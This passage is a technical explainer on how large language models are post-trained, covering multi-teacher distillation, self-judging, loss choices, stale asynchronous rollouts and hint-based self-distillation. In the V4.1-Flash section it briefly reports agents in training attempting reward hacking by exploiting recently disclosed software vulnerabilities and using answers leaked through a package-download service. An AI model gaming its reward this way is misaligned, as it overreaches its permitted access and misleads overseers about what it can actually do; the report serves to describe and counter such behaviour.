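In practice, DeepSeek has the student learn from the teacher that fits the task, and its training system sorts rollouts by teacher, so the weights mainly set how much each field counts. If the student instead learned from a mathematics teacher and a writing teacher on the same task, with equal weights, it would average their predictions. Where one gave two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gave them 0.1 and 0.9, the student would settle at 0.5 for each, which suits neither subject.

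DeepSeek gives no values for the weights, and they may not matter much. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) distilled five specialists into a student with 30 billion parameters. The specialists were trained for tasks that combine images and text, such as reading charts or finding buttons on a screen. The student's average score was 69.8 when they drew prompts equally from the five fields, and 69.5 to 69.8 under three schemes that shifted the shares between fields.

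DeepSeek also argues that distillation largely avoids the losses that often come with mixed reinforcement learning or with merging the specialists' weights. The evidence comparing distillation with mixed reinforcement learning is divided. Ma and colleagues found that distillation did slightly better, while Gao and colleagues found that plain distillation did much worse until they corrected for rollout length.

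Chang and colleagues' results support DeepSeek's rejection of merging, but also suggest that a merged model is a good starting point for distillation. An equal merge of their five specialists scored 67.6 with no further training, and 50 updates of distillation raised it to 69.8. A student that started from the original model needed 200 updates to reach 67.7. *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (2026) likewise reports that merged specialists are a better starting point than the checkpoint they all came from. DeepSeek has since started merging checkpoints between successive runs of reinforcement learning.

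### The policy as its own judge

DeepSeek uses verifiers while training the specialists. Rules and test cases set the reward wherever they can check an answer. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek dropped the usual separate reward model, which returns a single number. The policy itself grades each rollout using a written rubric, and reinforcement learning trains the same weights both to write answers and to judge them.

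DeepSeek argues that a judge needs the same reasoning ability as a writer, so one model can apply what it learns in one role to the other. It says this produces "highly robust scoring" from only a small, varied set of human annotations. A judge that learns along with the policy may also be harder to exploit than R1's fixed preference model.

A judge that shares the policy's weights may miss the errors that the policy makes. Suppose the policy writes four answers to a medical question, and two of them contain a plausible error that it can't recognize. If it prefers those two when judging because they look more complete, GRPO gives them an advantage of +1 and gives the two sound answers −1. If all four contain the error, their rewards may well be equal, and then nothing pushes the policy away from it. A separate judge also makes mistakes, but it is less likely to make the same ones as the policy.

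A good rubric reduces the problem by supplying information that the policy lacks, such as the correct dose, but it helps less with errors that its writer did not anticipate. The final stage gives little protection because its objective contains no reward. If a specialist has learned to write a persuasive mistake, the student learns to assign it a high probability.

The report doesn't compare this judge with a separate one. The closest evidence is a blind comparison in which human annotators rated V4-Pro against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 professional tasks in Chinese. V4-Pro won or tied 63% of the time, so judging its own answers evidently didn't stop the model from doing well with human judges. But the comparison can't isolate the judge's contribution, and 30 tasks are too few to reveal rare errors. A better test would be to train the same specialist twice, once with itself as judge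 and once with a model from another family, and ask experts to grade the answers on which the two judges disagree.

### One token or the whole vocabulary

MiMo-V2-Flash's update uses the teacher log-ratio of only the token the student sampled. DeepSeek argues that this estimate is noisy and "often causes training instability", so V4's loss compares the teacher's and student's distributions over the whole vocabulary at every position.

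The earlier two-token example, with student probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80 and teacher probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60, shows where the noise comes from. Consider the push on the first token's logit, the raw score from which the model computes its probability. When the student samples that token, the push is 0.69 × 0.80 ≈ 0.55. When it samples the other, the push is −0.29 × −0.20 ≈ 0.06. The average is

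$$0.20\times0.55+0.80\times0.06\approx0.16,$$

but no single sample gives that value, and the standard deviation is about 0.20, which is larger than the average itself. The full-vocabulary loss gives 0.16 every time. Both methods push in the right direction on average, and a batch with millions of tokens smooths out much of the difference. The noise also shrinks in absolute terms as the student approaches its teacher, because the log-ratios shrink.

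The exact comparison involves a lot of data at DeepSeek's scale, though. With a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens and four bytes per number, the teacher's probabilities for a million-token rollout would take up at least 400 gigabytes.

DeepSeek stores each teacher's final hidden states instead of its logits. A final hidden state is a list of a few thousand numbers that the model's last layer produces for each position. A fixed matrix, the prediction head, turns this list into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. When the learner needs a teacher's probabilities, it recovers them exactly by passing the hidden states through that teacher's prediction head. DeepSeek sorts the rollouts by teacher, so the learner loads each head once per batch and never holds more than one at a time. The rest of each teacher's weights stay in shared storage until that teacher has rollouts to score.

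*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar design with twelve teachers of 250 billion weights each. Sending a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, instead of one number for each of the 196,608 tokens in the vocabulary, cuts the data by a factor of 48. Without this, the teacher's output for one small batch would take up about 26 gigabytes, which is roughly 33,000 tokens of text at four bytes per number.

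Solar's developers also explain why they left the verifier out of the last stage. GRPO needs several rollouts per prompt to compare, while a teacher needs only one, so the same budget covers several times as many prompts. They argue that the specialists already reflect the rewards they were trained on. They accept that the student is less likely to surpass its teachers this way. MiMo-V2-Flash's developers instead added the verifier's advantage to the teacher's.

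### How much the extra information helps

Ma and colleagues found that comparing the teacher's 64 most likely tokens brought no clear gain with a same-origin teacher and broke down with an outside one. This may not contradict DeepSeek, because 64 tokens aren't the whole vocabulary and truncating the list causes its own problems. Zhang notes that it can hide alternatives the teacher supports.

Suppose the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the teacher gives them 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40. A common top-$k$ loss keeps only the student's $k$ most likely tokens and rescales both sets of probabilities to add up to one. With $k=2$, both sets become 2/3 and 1/3, so the loss is zero and the student learns nothing, even though the teacher gives the third token four times the probability that the student does.

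Keeping the teacher's most probable tokens instead can leave out tokens that the student overuses and to which the teacher assigns low probability, which reverse KL should penalize most. Such tokens are probably more common when the teacher's distribution is far from the student's. This could be why Ma and colleagues' 64-token run failed, but their experiment doesn't test whether it is.

Meng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation*, remove this bias by using the sampled token as well. With $S$ for the selected tokens, the gradient of the reverse KL splits into two sums:

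$$\nabla D_{\text{KL}}=\sum_{v\in S}\pi(v)\log\frac{\pi(v)}{q(v)}\nabla\log\pi(v)\;+\;\sum_{v\notin S}\pi(v)\log\frac{\pi(v)}{q(v)}\nabla\log\pi(v).$$

Their method computes the first sum exactly and without rescaling. If the sampled token lies outside $S$, it adds

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

for that token $y$. The student samples each such token with probability $\pi(y)$, so the added term equals the second sum on average. In the example, the student samples the third token a tenth of the time, and its log-ratio of ln(0.40/0.10) ≈ 1.39 then pushes its probability up. With $k=16$, the learner needs at most 17 terms per position, compared with about 152,000 for the full vocabulary of Qwen3, the model family they tested.

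The table shows their results beside those of Chang and colleagues. The first column of scores gives averages over five fields, and the other two give averages over seven mathematics tests. The teacher scored 47.7 on the mathematics tests.

| Loss | Chang, 30B student | Meng, 4B student | Meng, 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 67.6 | 21.8 | 17.7 |
| Sampled token | 68.1 | 40.7 | 24.2 |
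| Student's top 16 | 69.6 | 40.7 | 24.8 |
| Top 16 with the correction | not tested | 45.1 | 28.9 |
| Student's top 128 | 69.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Full vocabulary | 69.4 | not tested | not tested |

Both experiments support the view that a single token carries too little information. They give much weaker support to the claim of instability, since every sampled-token student in the table improved. Chang and colleagues' comparison covers only 50 updates, so the sampled-token run might have caught up later.

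The plain top-16 loss was as good as the full vocabulary in one experiment and no better than a single token in the other. The two groups used different versions of it. Meng and colleagues rescale the probabilities as in the example, while Chang and colleagues use a clipped policy gradient over the 16 tokens, which may avoid some of the bias.

Meng and colleagues didn't compute the loss over the full vocabulary because they considered it too computationally demanding. How demanding it is depends heavily on the software. Chang and colleagues' own training program runs the exact loss faster than verl runs their top-16 version. If the exact loss can run this fast, a corrected top-$k$ loss is mainly useful to developers who haven't built such a system. No experiment here compares the two losses directly.

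Other developers remain split between full-vocabulary and sampled-token distillation. Reflection combined two experts into Beam with a full-vocabulary reverse KL, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Motif 3* (2026) describes distillation from seven specialists using only the sampled token, even though the developers' code could handle the full vocabulary. Motif 3 and MiMo-V2-Flash show that large models can train successfully on sampled tokens. The instability DeepSeek encountered may occur only at DeepSeek's scale or on very long rollouts.

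### Why an interrupted rollout has to resume

DeepSeek's cluster can suspend any job to make room for a more urgent one, and hardware failures are common with so many chips. The simplest response to an interruption is to throw away the unfinished rollout and sample a new one from the same prompt. DeepSeek points out that this is mathematically wrong, because short answers are more likely to finish before the next interruption and so end up overrepresented.

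Suppose each stretch of 1,000 tokens survives with probability $s$, and write $L(y)$ for the length of answer $y$ in thousands of tokens. If the sampler starts again until an answer finishes, the finished answers follow the distribution

$$P(y)=\frac{\pi(y)\,s^{L(y)}}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y')\,s^{L(y')}}$$

instead of the policy's own distribution $\pi(y)$. Take $s=0.9$ and a policy that writes 1,000-token and 10,000-token answers equally often. A short answer survives with probability 0.9 and a long one with probability $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$. The share of short answers among those that finish is

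$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.35}\approx0.72.$$

Short answers would make up 72% of what the learner receives, even though they are only 50% of what the policy generates. At the same failure rate, only about one answer in 38,000 would reach 100,000 tokens.

The problem is which rollouts are missing, and importance weights can't correct for that. They only compare the probabilities of tokens that reached the learner, and the sampler recorded those probabilities correctly.

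DeepSeek's rollout service therefore writes each new token to a log as soon as the model generates it. When the scheduler suspends a job, the service also saves the KV cache (the model's intermediate results for the text so far), and generation later continues from the next token. If a machine fails and the cache is lost, the service rebuilds the cache by feeding the logged tokens back into the model, which is much faster than generating them again.

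Restarting with the same random seed would also remove the bias if the software gave bit-identical results each time. DeepSeek built such software, which also helps reduce the numerical mismatch between sampler and learner. However, a restart would still have to regenerate all the lost text.

Rollouts that use tools need a second log that records every command and its result. When a rollout resumes, the system replays the recorded results instead of running the commands again. Otherwise, a command that appends a line to a file could append it twice.

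### V4.1-Flash: the same methods on new tasks

DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash on 10 September and began to phase out V4-Pro, routing V4-Pro requests to the new model until a V4.1-Pro is ready. DeepSeek's (2026) release list also shows an updated V4.1-Flash in October. The September model's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), states that the model was trained with the same algorithms as V4. The last stage is still full-vocabulary distillation, now with over 40 teachers, some of which have a different architecture from the student.

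Most of the new work went into creating tasks, which DeepSeek trains the model to do itself. Each task has a problem, an environment and a way to verify the result, and the model is rewarded for making tasks that are difficult and correct. For coding tasks, one agent designs the task and its tests, other agents attempt it, and a separate agent checks their attempts for faulty tests and possible cheats. This adds to the worry about shared blind spots, because models from the same developer may now write the problem, the check and the solution. Running the tests at least gives a result that doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

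Despite the checks, DeepSeek often saw agents attempt reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Some exploited recently disclosed software vulnerabilities, and some obtained answers that had leaked through a service for downloading software packages. DeepSeek responded by tightening restrictions on each agent's environment.

DeepSeek credits the improved data and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains". On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, V4.1-Flash scores 74.2%, compared with 54.4% for V4-Flash. The report shows scores rising as reinforcement learning on the new tasks continues, which gives the claim some support. But V4.1-Flash also has a new architecture, nearly twice as many weights and new pre-training data, so the 20-point difference doesn't measure how much the tasks contributed.

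The infrastructure around the training loop changed more than the algorithms did. Nearly all of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning and distillation now runs asynchronously, which reintroduces the length bias in another form. Short rollouts finish first, so they fill the earliest batches even if nothing fails. DeepSeek discards some of these early rollouts and can limit how many rollouts from each dataset run at once. Solar's developers instead generate several batches' worth of rollouts before the first update, sort them by length, and draw each batch from the full range of lengths.

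DeepSeek counts finished rollouts from any group and starts a new prompt as soon as there are enough free places for all of that prompt's rollouts. Adding a full batch at a time had made the training metrics swing widely, and waiting for every rollout in a GRPO group to finish had held up the sampler until the slowest one was done.

When new weights are ready, DeepSeek continues a half-written rollout with them but keeps the cache that the old weights computed. Solar's system recomputes the cache, which takes time but lets the new weights process the whole text. DeepSeek limits how much off-policy text enters training and masks tokens that are too stale, in both distillation and reinforcement learning. It gives no figure for the staleness cutoff.

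## AsyncOPD: how stale a rollout can be when a teacher scores it

In *AsyncOPD*, Kang, Galim and colleagues (2026) measured how much a student's accuracy drops in distillation as its rollouts age, and which updates limit the drop.

A late rollout causes a different problem with a teacher than with a verifier. A verifier's advantage goes stale because the reward depends on how the old policy finished the rollout. A teacher scores each token from the text before it, called the prefix. If the teacher's weights are frozen and its only input is the prefix, its probabilities stay the same however late the learner uses them.

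The student's half of the log-ratio and the mix of prefixes do become stale. The learner can recompute the student's half. The mix is harder to correct, because the old student may often have started proofs in a way that the current student no longer uses, and only the product of all the earlier importance weights would correct for that. Kang and colleagues don't correct the mix, since the prefixes are fixed once the old student has written them, whatever update is chosen at a single token. They study the update at each prefix instead.

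### Forward and reverse KL on old text

With $q$ for the teacher and $\pi$ for the current student, these directions lower the two divergences at one prefix:

$$\text{forward KL: }\sum_v q(v)\,\nabla\log\pi(v),\qquad \text{reverse KL: }\sum_v \pi(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{\pi(v)}\,\nabla\log\pi(v).$$

If the learner had the teacher's probability for every token, a rollout's age would do no harm at a given prefix, because the old student's probabilities wouldn't enter the calculation. Kang and colleagues study systems where scoring the full vocabulary is impractical. The old student writes the text, the teacher scores a few tokens at each position, and the learner uses the stored scores later. The learner can recompute the student's probability for any token, but it has no teacher scores for tokens the teacher skipped.

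Forward KL weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities, so the teacher can select the important tokens when it scores the text. This isn't possible with reverse KL, which weights tokens by the current student's probabilities, because that version of the student doesn't exist yet during scoring.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the system stores teacher scores for two of them, and the student has changed a lot since it generated the text.

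| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old student | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Current student | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The current student gives C five times the teacher's probability. The next table shows the push on each token's logit.

| Divergence and stored scores | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, all three tokens | +0.30 | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| Forward KL, teacher's top two (A, B) | +0.32 | +0.13 | −0.45 |
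| Reverse KL, all three tokens | +0.29 | +0.25 | −0.54 |
| Reverse KL, current student's top two (B, C) | +0.14 | +0.30 | −0.45 |
| Reverse KL, old student's top two (A, B) | +0.13 | +0.01 | −0.13 |

The teacher's top two are A and B whichever student wrote the text, so the forward-KL update doesn't get worse with age. Reverse KL would work fairly well with the current student's top two, but the system stored the old student's, and three-quarters of the push against C disappears. (These figures use the stored probabilities as they are. Some programs rescale them to add up to one, which removes the push on C under either divergence if C isn't stored.)

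Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 57,630 difficult math problems, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher. They varied the lag between generating a batch and training on it from 0 to 128 batches, with four weight updates per batch. Reverse KL gave higher accuracy than forward KL with fresh rollouts, but its accuracy fell faster as the lag grew and eventually dropped below forward KL's.

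This comparison changed more than the divergence, because the forward-KL runs used several teacher scores per position and the reverse-KL runs used PPO-style updates on sampled tokens. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) better separated the effect of the divergence from the effect of who wrote the text, by varying the two independently and comparing distributions over the whole vocabulary. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama student, average accuracy on three reasoning tasks stayed between 71% and 73% under forward KL, whether the student or the teacher wrote the text and at both learning rates tested. Under reverse KL, it ranged from 35% to 72%.

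No teacher scores were missing in that experiment, so something else must also make reverse KL fragile. Piskorz and colleagues point to the size of the gradient. Under forward KL, the negative gradient on a logit is $q-\pi$, which lies between −1 and 1. Under reverse KL, it contains $\log(\pi/q)$, which has no upper limit when the student favours a token that the teacher almost rules out. Their evidence on staleness is indirect because they compared student-written with teacher-written text, not old text with new.

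Stale rollouts can also hurt training that uses forward KL. *Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used forward KL over the whole vocabulary, and its teacher was a frozen copy of the student that could see the solution. Asynchronous training at an average staleness of 5 to 7 updates lowered mathematics scores by 0.5 to 1.3 points. The old prefixes are the most likely cause, because the teacher's scores were complete and couldn't become outdated. Discarding rollouts more than 6 updates old recovered most of the lost points in the two larger models.

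### Recomputing the log-ratio

Much of reverse KL's weakness in the AsyncOPD experiments came from using an outdated log-ratio. In the three-token example, the log-ratio was −0.18 for A and 0 for C when the rollout was generated. With the current student's probabilities, it is +0.92 for A and −1.61 for C. An update that uses the old values therefore discourages A, which it should encourage, and does nothing directly to discourage C.

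Kang and colleagues tested both log-ratios with PPO's clip, without it, and with M2PO, a method from asynchronous reinforcement learning that limits the spread of the importance weights. They fitted a line to accuracy against the logarithm of the lag. These are the slopes on AIME 2025, with the loss each line implies at a lag of 128 batches:

| Log-ratio | Limit on importance weights | Points lost per doubling of the lag | Points lost at 128 |
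|---|---|---|---|
| From the old student | None | 3.69 | 26 |
| From the old student | PPO clip | 1.42 | 10 |
| From the old student | M2PO | 0.78 | 5 |
| Recomputed | PPO clip | 1.88 | 13 |
| Recomputed | M2PO | 0.81 | 6 |
| Recomputed | None | 0.38 | 3 |

Recomputing the log-ratio and leaving the weights alone worked best. AReaL's two-policy clip did so badly that its curve fell outside the plotted range.

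The clip helps the old log-ratio but hurts the recomputed one, probably because the recomputed log-ratio already shrinks to zero as the student's probability approaches the teacher's. The old log-ratio stays the same size, so it keeps pushing the student's probability in the same direction even after the student has caught up. Kang and colleagues found that recomputing already reduced the largest importance weights at a lag of 64, so adding a clip mostly discards useful updates. A verifier's advantage doesn't shrink in this way, which may be why methods designed for verifiers didn't transfer to teacher scoring.

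### Storing more teacher scores

The learner still has to choose which tokens the teacher scores. Choosing the old student's most likely tokens gives a low-noise but biased update, because they don't include C, and reweighting A and B can't correct for the omission.

With importance weighting, a token sampled from the old student gives the right update on average, as long as the old student gave every token some probability. In the example, the old student samples C one time in ten, and C gets a weight of 0.50/0.10 = 5. But a one-token estimate of the reverse KL is very noisy. Its standard deviation is 2.5, while the true value is 0.54.

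As a remedy, *AsyncOPD* samples several possible next tokens at each position and has the teacher score them all, while the rollout continues from only one. With a verifier this would take much more compute, since each alternative would need a finished rollout before the verifier could judge it. In the example, 16 samples reduce the standard deviation to 0.63. In training at a lag of 128, 4 samples cut the variance of the estimate over a whole rollout to 34% of its one-sample value, and 64 samples cut it to 11%. Accuracy at long lags improved clearly with 4 samples and changed little beyond that.

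Meng and colleagues' corrected top-$k$ loss adds a sampled token from outside the list. It should also work with an old list if the learner gives that token its importance weight. Kang and colleagues compared sampling only with plain top-$k$ lists.

### The gain in throughput

The finished system generates rollouts, scores them and trains the student at the same time, with at most five batches in the pipeline. On one machine with eight GPUs, it processed 1.6 to 3.8 times as many training tokens per second as synchronous training, with students of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Final accuracy on AIME 2024 was within about 2 points of the synchronous runs, above or below.

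The median speedup across the twelve comparisons is about 2.3x. The 3.8x speedup comes from a 4B student whose synchronous baseline was unusually slow, at 4,500 tokens per second with 64 samples per position, compared with 7,400 with one. The 8B student's baseline was faster with 64 samples than with one, so the number of samples can't fully explain the 4B student's slow baseline.

Short lags are also enough to reach these speeds. At a lag of 4 batches, the fitted lines imply a loss of 3.3 points with the clipped old log-ratio and 0.9 points with the recomputed one.

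### f-OPD: a freshness score for each rollout

Two rollouts of the same age can differ in how much the student has since changed on that kind of text. Chen, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *f-OPD*, therefore give each one a freshness score,

$$f=\frac{1}{K+1}\exp\!\left(-\alpha\sqrt{D_{\text{student}}}-\beta\sqrt{D_{\text{teacher}}}\right),$$

where $K$ is the staleness and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. $D_{\text{student}}$ is the KL between the current and old students' predictions on the stored text. $D_{\text{teacher}}$ compares the teacher's predictions now with those it made when it scored the text. It is zero if the teacher reads only the prefix, but the teacher may also read other material that has changed in the meantime.

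The learner weights each rollout by the amount its score exceeds a threshold. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.1 and two rollouts are both 3 updates old. If the terms in the exponent add up to 0.2 for the first, its score is 0.20 and its weight is 0.10. If they add up to 1.0 for the second, its score is 0.09, which is below the threshold, so its weight is 0. f-OPD also penalizes the student for moving away from the policy that generated the text, and replaces the stored rollouts when their average freshness gets too low.

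Chen and colleagues tested lags of up to 8 updates on mathematics, mathematics with tools, and software repair. The damage grew with the length of the task, and at a lag of 8 the software agent lost about 40% of its performance. Their main comparison on software repair used students with 8 billion weights and five runs per method:

| Method | Tasks solved (%) | Runs that collapsed | Relative throughput |
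|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous distillation | 41.8 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Asynchronous distillation | 26.8 | 3 | 1.61 |
| Asynchronous, weighted by age alone | 34.9 | 2 | 1.54 |
| f-OPD | 39.4 | 0 | 1.46 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.1 | 0 | 2.18 |

The extra information in the freshness score seems useful, although some of f-OPD's lead over weighting by age comes from its other two measures. Fine-tuning on prewritten solutions did almost as well and ran faster, so the case for f-OPD is weaker where good solutions already exist.

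A lag of 8 updates is only 2 of Kang and colleagues' batches, and a lag that small did little harm in mathematics. Task length is a plausible reason for the difference. A software agent's early commands change the files and error messages it sees later, so the old student's prefixes can soon differ considerably from the current student's. *AsyncOPD* includes no such tasks. *DivOPD* (2026) describes a system for multi-turn agents with two simpler safeguards. The system discards turns from policies that are too old and recomputes the student's log-probabilities just before each update.

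### Lightning OPD: scoring the rollouts once

At the longest lag, Kang and colleagues' students trained on text from the untrained starting model for about 128 of their 200 batches. *Lightning OPD* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026) uses such text for the whole run. Before distillation begins, a fine-tuned student writes one answer to each prompt. The teacher scores every token once, after which the developers can shut the teacher down. At each update, the learner recomputes the student's term in the log-ratio but applies no importance weight for the age of the text.

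| | 4B student, 8B teacher | 8B student, 32B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 before distillation | 56.7 | 63.7 |
| With a live teacher | 65.4 | 68.5 |
| Lightning OPD | 68.1 | 69.9 |
| GPU-hours with a live teacher | 72 | 120 |
| GPU-hours for Lightning OPD | 20 | 30 |

The 30 GPU-hours consist of 10 for writing the answers, 4 for scoring them and 16 for training, and exclude the earlier fine-tuning. The method can work because the student changes very little. In the 4B run, the average ratio of its current to its original token probabilities fell from 1 to 0.94 and stayed there.

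Lightning OPD depends on a condition that Wu and colleagues call teacher consistency: the teacher that scores the rollouts must be the model that wrote the student's fine-tuning data. With $q_{\text{data}}$ for that model and $q$ for the scoring teacher,

$$\log\frac{q}{\pi}=\log\frac{q_{\text{data}}}{\pi}+\log\frac{q}{q_{\text{data}}}.$$

The last term measures how the two teachers differ, and much of that difference may be style. Suppose sentences in the fine-tuning data often start with "So", and the student has learned to give that word a probability of 0.50. A new teacher that usually writes "Therefore" gives it 0.05. The log-ratio is about −2.3 even though the reasoning is fine, and the same penalty recurs across rollouts.

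When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B student on one teacher's text and scored it with another, QwQ-32B, Lightning OPD's result fell by 6.8 points to 63.1%, slightly below the student's starting score. The same mismatch lowered the result of distillation with a live teacher by 3.7 points. Using the same teacher for both steps matters less when the teacher is live, and Thinking Machines' student gained 10 points even though its fine-tuning data came from a different model than its teacher.

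Wu, Han and Cai (2026), in *Lightning OPD 2.0*, try to remove the stylistic part. They use other rollouts to estimate the usual disagreement for each token, based on the token itself, its position in the answer and how improbable it was under the student model. They then subtract this estimate from the teacher's score. With a mismatched 30B teacher, the correction raised the 4B student's average on three mathematics tests from 48.6 to 51.7. The original method still did better with the smaller, consistent 8B teacher, averaging 55.4 on the same tests.

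*Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced Lightning OPD's success in mathematics with a 4B student, but found that consistency wasn't enough on questions that require several rounds of searching. With a consistent 32B teacher, the student's average correctness score fell from 45.2 to 42.1, while a live teacher raised it to 48.4.

AsyncOPD traces the failure to storing the teacher's score for only one token at each position. Suppose the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, the teacher gives them 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the stored text contains the first. The loss stops changing the student once that token's probability falls to 0.50, however the remaining 0.50 is split between the other two. If it is split equally, the student ends up at 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, which is flatter than the teacher's distribution and wrong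 for both of the other tokens. Fresh sampling would eventually draw those tokens too and correct their probabilities. The students in the search experiment did become much less certain of their next token, as this explanation predicts, but that doesn't prove flattening caused the lower scores.

Sun and colleagues address this by storing probabilities for several candidate tokens at selected positions, plus the combined probability of the remaining tokens. This raised the search score to 49.5 with 13.8 GPU-hours of training, whereas training with the live teacher took 146 GPU-hours. In both asynchronous and offline distillation, a few extra teacher scores per position fix much of the problem and take little compute.

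### Larger models

The difference between the two divergences follows from their formulas, so it should hold at any model size. The lag a run can tolerate has to be measured, because it depends on how far each update moves the policy and how long the tasks are. None of these experiments compares fresh with stale distillation in a student above 8 billion parameters. Lightning OPD raised a 30B mixture-of-experts student from 66.8% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, but distillation with a live teacher ran out of memory on the same eight GPUs, so there is no score to compare it with.

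Among the largest developers, DeepSeek and the makers of Solar store the teacher's hidden states and can recover its probability for every token, so they no longer have to worry about missing scores, but old prefixes are still a problem. Kang and colleagues capped answers at 16,384 tokens, while DeepSeek-V4's rollouts can run to a million tokens and often involve tools. For such runs, f-OPD's losses on software repair at a lag of 8 updates are probably a better guide than AsyncOPD's tolerance of much longer lags in mathematics.

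## Composer 2.5: the model with a hint as its own teacher

Most of the teachers so far were separate models that a developer had to train first. For Composer 2.5, a coding model released in May 2026, the code editor company Cursor instead used the policy itself as the teacher, with a short hint added to its context. This teacher scores individual tokens.

Cursor needed token-level scores because its rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano explains that the previous model, Composer 2, has a context window of 200,000 tokens but works through millions in training, because it learns to summarize its progress and continue from the summary. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the final reward applies to every token in this chain, including the summaries. This reward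 favours summaries that keep the right details but gives very little information about any one step. If a rollout includes 300 tool calls, one of which fails harmlessly, and the tests pass at the end, the failed call gets the same positive advantage as the other 299.

### A hint for one turn

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes such a case. The model calls a tool that isn't available, receives a "Tool not found" error and carries on with valid calls. The training program returns to the turn with the mistake and inserts a reminder that lists the available tools. It then computes the probabilities the model assigns to that turn's tokens with the reminder in context, and uses them as the target. A KL loss moves the model's probabilities without the reminder towards this target for that turn only, while the reward still covers the whole rollout.

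The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration and assume that each tool's name is a single token. Half the rollouts in the group passed their tests, including this one, so its advantage, before any division by the standard deviation, is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

| | Missing tool | Real search tool | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without the hint | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Probability with the hint | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
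| Push on the logit from the reward | +0.20 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Push on the logit from the hint (reverse KL) | −1.03 | +0.80 | +0.23 |

The reward alone makes the mistake more likely, because the rollout succeeded despite it. If the two losses have equal weight, the total push on the missing tool is −0.83, and most of the freed probability goes to the tool the model should have called. With forward KL, the hint's push would be −0.58, which still outweighs the reward. Cursor doesn't say which direction it uses or how heavily it weights the hint.

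Cursor had already penalised Composer 2 for some kinds of poor tool call, such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. But a penalty that lowers a rollout's reward applies to every token in the rollout, whereas the hint limits the correction to one turn. Cursor used hints for behaviours including coding style and how the model communicates with users.

### Self-distillation with solutions and error messages

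Two groups had published closely related methods in January 2026. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). The student receives a mathematics problem and generates a rollout. The teacher, a frozen copy of the starting model, receives the same problem with a reference solution and scores the whole vocabulary at each position in the student's rollout.

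They compared OPSD with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO on the same dataset, using Qwen3 models of three sizes. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

| Method | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.1 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the solutions | 35.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, best checkpoint within 500 updates | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| OPSD after 100 updates | 42.5 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
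| OPSD, best checkpoint within 100 updates | 43.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |

The students got worse when they imitated the solutions but improved when only the teacher could see them. Zhao and colleagues attribute the losses from imitation to the solutions' concise style, which shortened the students' reasoning. OPSD's lead over GRPO is less certain. It is large only for the smallest model, and for the other two it depends on picking OPSD's best checkpoint by its test score. OPSD's advantage in compute is much clearer, since it used one rollout of 1,024 tokens per problem while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000.

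A teacher that can see a solution also tends to write differently. Zhao and colleagues found that the teacher and student disagreed most on stylistic words, such as the connectives between steps of reasoning, rather than on the mathematics. Performance collapsed when there was no limit on how much any one vocabulary entry could add to the loss. A hint about one tool call could also change the teacher's style, although restricting the loss to a single turn should limit the effect.

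Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, is closer to Cursor's method because its teacher reads feedback on what the student actually did. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, write the advantage of token $y_t$ as

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $x$ is the task, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $f$ is the feedback. This is the teacher log-ratio with the same model on both sides. In one of their examples, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With that sentence in its context, the model lowers the probability of the few tokens that set the end of the range and leaves most others nearly unchanged.

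The feedback can be an error message or a successful rollout from the same group. When every rollout in a group fails, GRPO provides no training signal, but an error message is still useful.

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, SDPO brought Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Both methods trained on these same problems using half of each problem's tests, and the final score used all the tests, so neither figure measures performance on unseen problems. The comparison is still fair because both methods had access to the same tests during training.

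To find where the gain came from, Hübotter and colleagues also tested a version of SDPO that averaged the advantages over each rollout, so that every token received the same advantage, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, which means the feedback contained useful information beyond pass or fail. Giving each token its own advantage improved the result further, and scoring 100 possible tokens at each position was better than scoring one. Cursor's argument for hints depends on the benefit of locating a mistake, and these results are the best controlled evidence of that benefit.

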